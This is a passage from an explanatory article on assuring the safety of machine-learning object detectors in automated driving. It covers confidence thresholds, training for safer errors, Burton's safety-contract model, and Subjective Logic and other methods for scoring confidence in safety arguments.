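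Taylor and colleagues use a related technique to set their confidence threshold. Under their formula, with n labelled images, the limit on the average share of missed objects can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), even if the detector misses nothing. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 images.

These guarantees hold only if the labelled images and the new ones are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same pool. Night or fog breaks this assumption. When Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each condition, they brought the miss rate at night back within 20 per cent, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A post-processor would enlarge each of these false boxes, leaving a car hardly any room to move between them. A miss rate of 20 per cent is also far too high for a car that relies on this detector alone.

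### Training the detector to make safer errors

A different approach is to change which errors the detector makes. In their 2026 study of 3D detection, Liao, Esen, Knoll and Cheng trained with a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. A point's weight is the ratio of the object centre's distance from the car to the point's own distance, raised to a fixed power. For an object centred 10 m ahead, a point 8 m ahead has a weight of 1.56 if the power is 2 and 2.44 if it is 4.

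They added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a system that learns detection and path planning together, and compared it with SparseDrive trained in the usual way. Each result is the average of ten training runs on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The collision rate fell from 0.111 per cent to 0.086 per cent with a power of 2, and to 0.078 per cent with a power of 4, which is a 29.7 per cent reduction from the original rate. The usual detection score fell slightly, from 52.43 to 51.46.

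This test was open-loop, which means that no car drove the planned path, even in simulation. The other road users did not react, and the car never had to deal with the consequences of its plan. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes how researchers calculate such a collision rate. They place a box for the car at points along its planned path and check whether it touches the boxes of recorded vehicles and pedestrians.

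Baselines on this benchmark also vary. The system's original paper, *SparseDrive* (2024), reports a collision rate of 0.06 per cent for its best version, lower than any of the three figures above. The comparison by Liao and colleagues is still informative because they changed only the training objective, but they report averages without the spread between runs.

In closed-loop simulation, the car's movements change what it sees next. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive collided in 28.0 per cent of such tests, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 52.7 per cent. These tests stage dangerous situations, so the rates are not comparable with those for ordinary driving. The first study also found that better open-loop results need not mean fewer closed-loop collisions. After training on one set of extra scenes, a second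 system, DiffusionDrive, had its lowest collision rate in an open-loop test of dangerous scenes, but its closed-loop collision rate rose from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent.

The lower collision rate is evidence that the placement of boxes affects the planned path, an effect the 2021 proof leaves out. It cannot replace a premise of that proof, because the premises concern every image and the collision rate is an average. The retrained network might miss a pedestrian that the old one detected. Developers would also have to measure the enlargement factors again, since the new network predicts different boxes. The improvement would not show up in the condition of the 2022 theorem either, because that condition is about ordinary IoU. The retrained network's average IoU was slightly lower than the old network's, at 43.51 per cent compared with 43.97.

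## How are tests, verification and runtime checks combined into a claim about residual risk?

The developers of a pedestrian detector may have a miss rate from a test set, a formal result about small changes to a few images, a monitor that runs in the car, and a record of how they chose the training data. None of these shows by itself that the residual risk is tolerable. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) proposed a way to combine them. He thanked Cheng for suggestions on the paper.

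In the model, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves the network with a functional insufficiency. When a triggering condition exposes this insufficiency, the network produces a wrong output. The wrong output leads to a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and the system does something unsafe. Developers can intervene at any of these points. The 2021 paper's post-processor acts after the network has made its error.

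### The safety contract

Burton states what the system must do as a contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the vehicle, M for the machine learning system, including its post-processing, and G for the guarantees its output must meet. If A means "the image comes from the ODD" and G means "the enlarged box covers the pedestrian", the contract is goal G1 of the 2021 proof.

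G can also be less strict than G1 and allow for a missed frame. In Burton's pedestrian example, the system must detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, often and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Developers have to choose the range, N and the tolerances.

Since nobody can prove the contract for every possible input, Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

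P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

The acceptance criterion (AC) is here the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantees. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs in operation, so the mix of inputs can decide whether the system passes. Suppose AC is 0.999 and a detector meets its guarantees for 99.99 per cent of inputs by day and 99 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of inputs come from night driving, the overall probability is 0.9994 and the detector passes, but at 10 per cent the probability falls to 0.9989 and it fails.

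Burton points out that developers can never know this distribution exactly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. They have to use a measured failure rate instead, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tested inputs that satisfy A. This gives every test input the same weight, so the result depends on how well the test set matches the inputs the car encounters on the road.

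### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence into four categories. A table in his paper lists error classes for a pedestrian detector, including false negatives (missed pedestrians) that occur because the network generalises poorly from its training data.

The first category is the failure rate of the whole system. Developers run it on a representative test set and count the pedestrians it misses. The lower the rate they want to demonstrate, the more precise their estimate has to be, and for most safety-related functions they cannot sample enough of the input space.

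They therefore also test specific properties of the network, the second category. For missed pedestrians, they would check whether the network handles every relevant class of conditions, and whether its misses are scattered or occur in consecutive frames. Later processing may filter out a miss in a single frame, but a run of misses is harder to detect. This category also includes formal verification, which can show, for example, that small changes to an image do not alter the output. That is evidence about a different row of the table, misses due to a lack of robustness.

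The third category covers measures that work during operation. In his table, Burton suggests comparing the detector's output with data from other sensors, and elsewhere he mentions using radar to find places where the camera may have missed something. Developers judge such a measure by its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors it detects. If the camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and the radar check catches 90 per cent of those, 0.2 per cent of pedestrians remain undetected. This figure holds on the road only if the radar check works as well there as in the tests.

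If the result is still not good enough, developers turn to the fourth category, design-time measures. The table lists a balanced training set, which they judge by how much of a model of the ODD it covers. They retrain the network, collect the other evidence again, and repeat this until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications they will also have to narrow the conditions in which the system may operate.

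The categories affect one another. Burton notes that filters can remove many false alarms, but there may be no effective runtime measure against some missed objects. Developers may therefore be better off training a network that misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms, even if it scores lower on a standard benchmark.

### An inductive last step

Under Burton's final formula, developers may infer that the system meets the acceptance criterion if every tested property meets its validation target and every runtime measure reaches its required diagnostic coverage. He marks this inference as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more credible but does not guarantee it. He calls the gap between the evidence and the conclusion a "leap of faith" and asks developers to make it as small as possible.

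The 2021 proof is deductive and relies on premise E1 to extend results from the training data to the road. Burton's version makes this leap easier to see, because it occurs where the reader has to accept or reject the claim. But his formula provides no way to measure the leap, and no rule for deriving the targets from the acceptance criterion or calculating how much risk remains once the system has met them.

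### The objection to confidence scores

One way to measure the gap is to give each piece of evidence a confidence score and use these to calculate a score for the top claim. Many such methods use Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief and allows some belief to remain uncommitted. If a witness who is 80 per cent reliable reports rain, the theory assigns 0.8 to rain and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, whereas ordinary probability must divide that 0.2 between rain and no rain.

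Cheng and colleagues objected to this use of the theory in 2021. G1 does not follow from E1 and E2 without E3, the premise that the labels cover the pedestrians. Someone with full confidence in E1 and E2 might still combine them and conclude with full confidence that G1 holds. The three authors concluded that a confidence score combined this way is only an upper bound.

The paper does not specify exactly what the score bounds, so the following analysis goes beyond it. The score limits how much support this particular argument gives to G1, but it is not an upper bound on the probability that G1 is true. If some labels are far too big, the enlarged boxes may fail to cover them, which makes E2 false, and still cover every pedestrian. G1 can therefore be certain even when confidence in E2 is low.

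A valid argument also sets a lower limit on the probability of its conclusion. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its probability is at least 1 minus the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. If those are 0.05 for E1, 0.01 for E2, 0.02 for E3 and zero for the geometrical fact E4, G1 has a probability of at least 0.92. This holds even if the premises are not independent. Without E3 there is no such limit, because G1 could be certainly false even if E1 and E2 were both certain.

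The lower bound on confidence falls quickly as arguments grow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this "sum of doubts" calculation to a fragment of a safety case with seven components. The developers would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to reach 95 per cent confidence in the fragment. Multiplying the seven confidences instead gives almost the same requirement.

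The objection applies to any calculus that scores the premises but assumes the inferences between them are appropriate. At least one method based on Dempster-Shafer theory avoids this problem. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a 2019 method that scores how appropriate each inference is as well as how trustworthy each claim is.

### Subjective Logic

Herd and Burton prefer Subjective Logic, a related calculus with a wider choice of rules for combining evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part that the evidence leaves open. With r successes and s failures, they are usually

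belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

For 98 successes and 2 failures, this gives 0.961, 0.020 and 0.020. With 9,800 successes and 200 failures, the success rate is still 98 per cent, but the uncertainty drops to 0.0002. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability of the claim without any evidence. It is often 0.5 and determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the expected value.

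In *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (2024), Herd and colleagues apply this calculus to the safety contract, which they divide into two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the system meets its guarantees if the assumptions hold. The resilience claim is that it still does so if they fail, for instance because a monitor notices the problem and switches the function off. In terms of ordinary probability, the two combine as follows:

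P(G) = P(A) × P(G if A) + P(not A) × P(G if not A)

Cheng and his colleagues use the example of a network that recognises construction signs so that a motorway pilot can hand control back to the driver. In tests it recognised 500 signs and missed 10. The assumptions are that the camera works properly and that the weather is as specified. They had no measurements for these assumptions, so they converted the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers. They assumed that nothing was known about resilience.

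| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Lower bound (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.780 |
| Resilience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Guarantees are met | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.980 | 0.896 |

The expected value in the last row looks too high. With the table's figures, the probability formula gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94. The reported opinion gives 0.98 only if the base rate is about 0.98 instead of 0.5. A base rate that high assumes, without evidence, that the network recognises signs about as well with a faulty camera as with a working one. The lower bound of 0.896 is the safer figure to quote.

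The example only partly addresses the 2021 objection. It scores the step from the assumptions to the guarantees, but it copies the opinion on the test result unchanged to the sufficiency claim. If the test images were badly labelled or unlike those on the road, the calculation would not reflect it.

### Scoring every step, and updating the scores

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by giving every link in a GSN diagram two opinions about the conclusion, one for when the premise is true and one for when it is false. In the paper's example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true. Even with total belief in all three pieces of evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, and the other 0.14 is uncertainty from the links.

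With this method, an assessor of the first 2021 argument would have to score how strongly E1 and E2 support G1. The score would be low if the assessor noticed that the labels were missing from the argument and high otherwise. Unlike the theorem prover, the calculation would not expose the mistake. Most of the rules for combining evidence also assume that the sources are independent, which is often untrue when several measurements use the same data set or network.

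In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) keep revising the scores after release. They start from the test results of a traffic-cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In a driving simulator, a monitor then checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Simply adding ten such frames to the test counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952. They therefore chose a rule that immediately moves belief to disbelief when violations occur and restores it slowly afterwards.

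This makes the score a useful alarm, but it also means that the score no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds, so developers can't compare it directly with an acceptance criterion. The monitor gets the cones' positions from the simulator. A car on the road would need another source for them.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address the mix of conditions that Burton's probability condition depends on by dividing the ODD into situations, keeping a separate opinion for each, and weighting these opinions by how often each situation occurs. They tested a detector on street images from BDD100K, where it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, an expected success rate of 0.653. The rate was 0.650 in clear daylight but 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk. Only 22 observations came from such fog, of which the detector got 5 right, and the uncertainty there was 0.083.

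The weighted overall estimate is also 0.653, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled figure because it reflects the limited evidence for rare situations and doubt about how often they occur. An engineer can see from the separate opinions where to collect more data or forbid the car to drive.

But each added feature multiplies the number of situations, and many will have hardly any data. The test set held only one example of an extreme case, a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Within a situation, the method counts a missed pedestrian directly in front of the car the same as one far away. It also can't account for situations that nobody has defined.

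### The case against numbers

Engineers rarely use such methods, and Diemert and Weber (2025) give several reasons in *Certus*. Nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable but 0.92 should not, and a manager may misread 0.93 as a 7 per cent chance that the system will fail. One Dempster-Shafer method requires four values for every claim at the bottom of the argument and at least three for every step. There is also little empirical evidence that the results are trustworthy.

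Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that readers cannot tell from a number how it was obtained. A score of 0.9 could come from thousands of tests or from a guess. Subjective Logic is less open to this objection because it states uncertainty separately, but someone still has to choose the opinions for which there are no data. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, acknowledge that confidence scores are themselves uncertain and depend on subjective judgement, and call for qualitative arguments alongside quantitative evidence.

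Hafver and colleagues use only three values: true, false and uncertain. If the justification for a step is not established, its conclusion is uncertain, whatever the status of the claims below it. This rule gives the right answer in the 2021 example without arithmetic, because G1 remains uncertain until someone justifies the step from labels to people.

The example from Cheng and his colleagues has a similar gap. A network finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do, but experts might find more when they inspect the structure itself. This one doubt makes the top claim uncertain. The method is strict, and Cheng's team has not yet tested it on real cases. It also doesn't help developers decide which of many doubts to tackle first. Rough numbers would be useful for that.

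### Deduction or several kinds of reasoning

Hafver and colleagues take much of their approach from Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Every reasoning step needs a justification that makes it deductive, and inductive judgement is confined mainly to the point where evidence enters the argument. If a claim is about probability, they recommend stating the probability in the claim, as in "the failure probability is less than one in a thousand per year", and using statistical analysis as evidence.

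Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases for AI need empirical, statistical and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation) alongside deduction. Developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. They often have no correct answers to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier may also update the model after the assessment, and the owner has no control over this.

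The two positions are closer than they seem. Burton's last step becomes deductive if developers add the premise that any system that meets all the targets also meets the acceptance criterion, but this premise is as uncertain as the original step. Adding it is worthwhile for a pedestrian detector that stays fixed between releases, because the argument has few steps and a missing premise can be fatal. Lee and colleagues' points matter more for a general-purpose model whose behaviour may change after the assessment.

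Neither position removes the need for statistics, because ISO 21448 requires quantitative targets. Burton accepted in 2022 that the safety of machine learning would depend on statistical arguments about failure rates, but added that developers need to understand what causes the failures. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose several extensions to the usual methods and say that together these "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.
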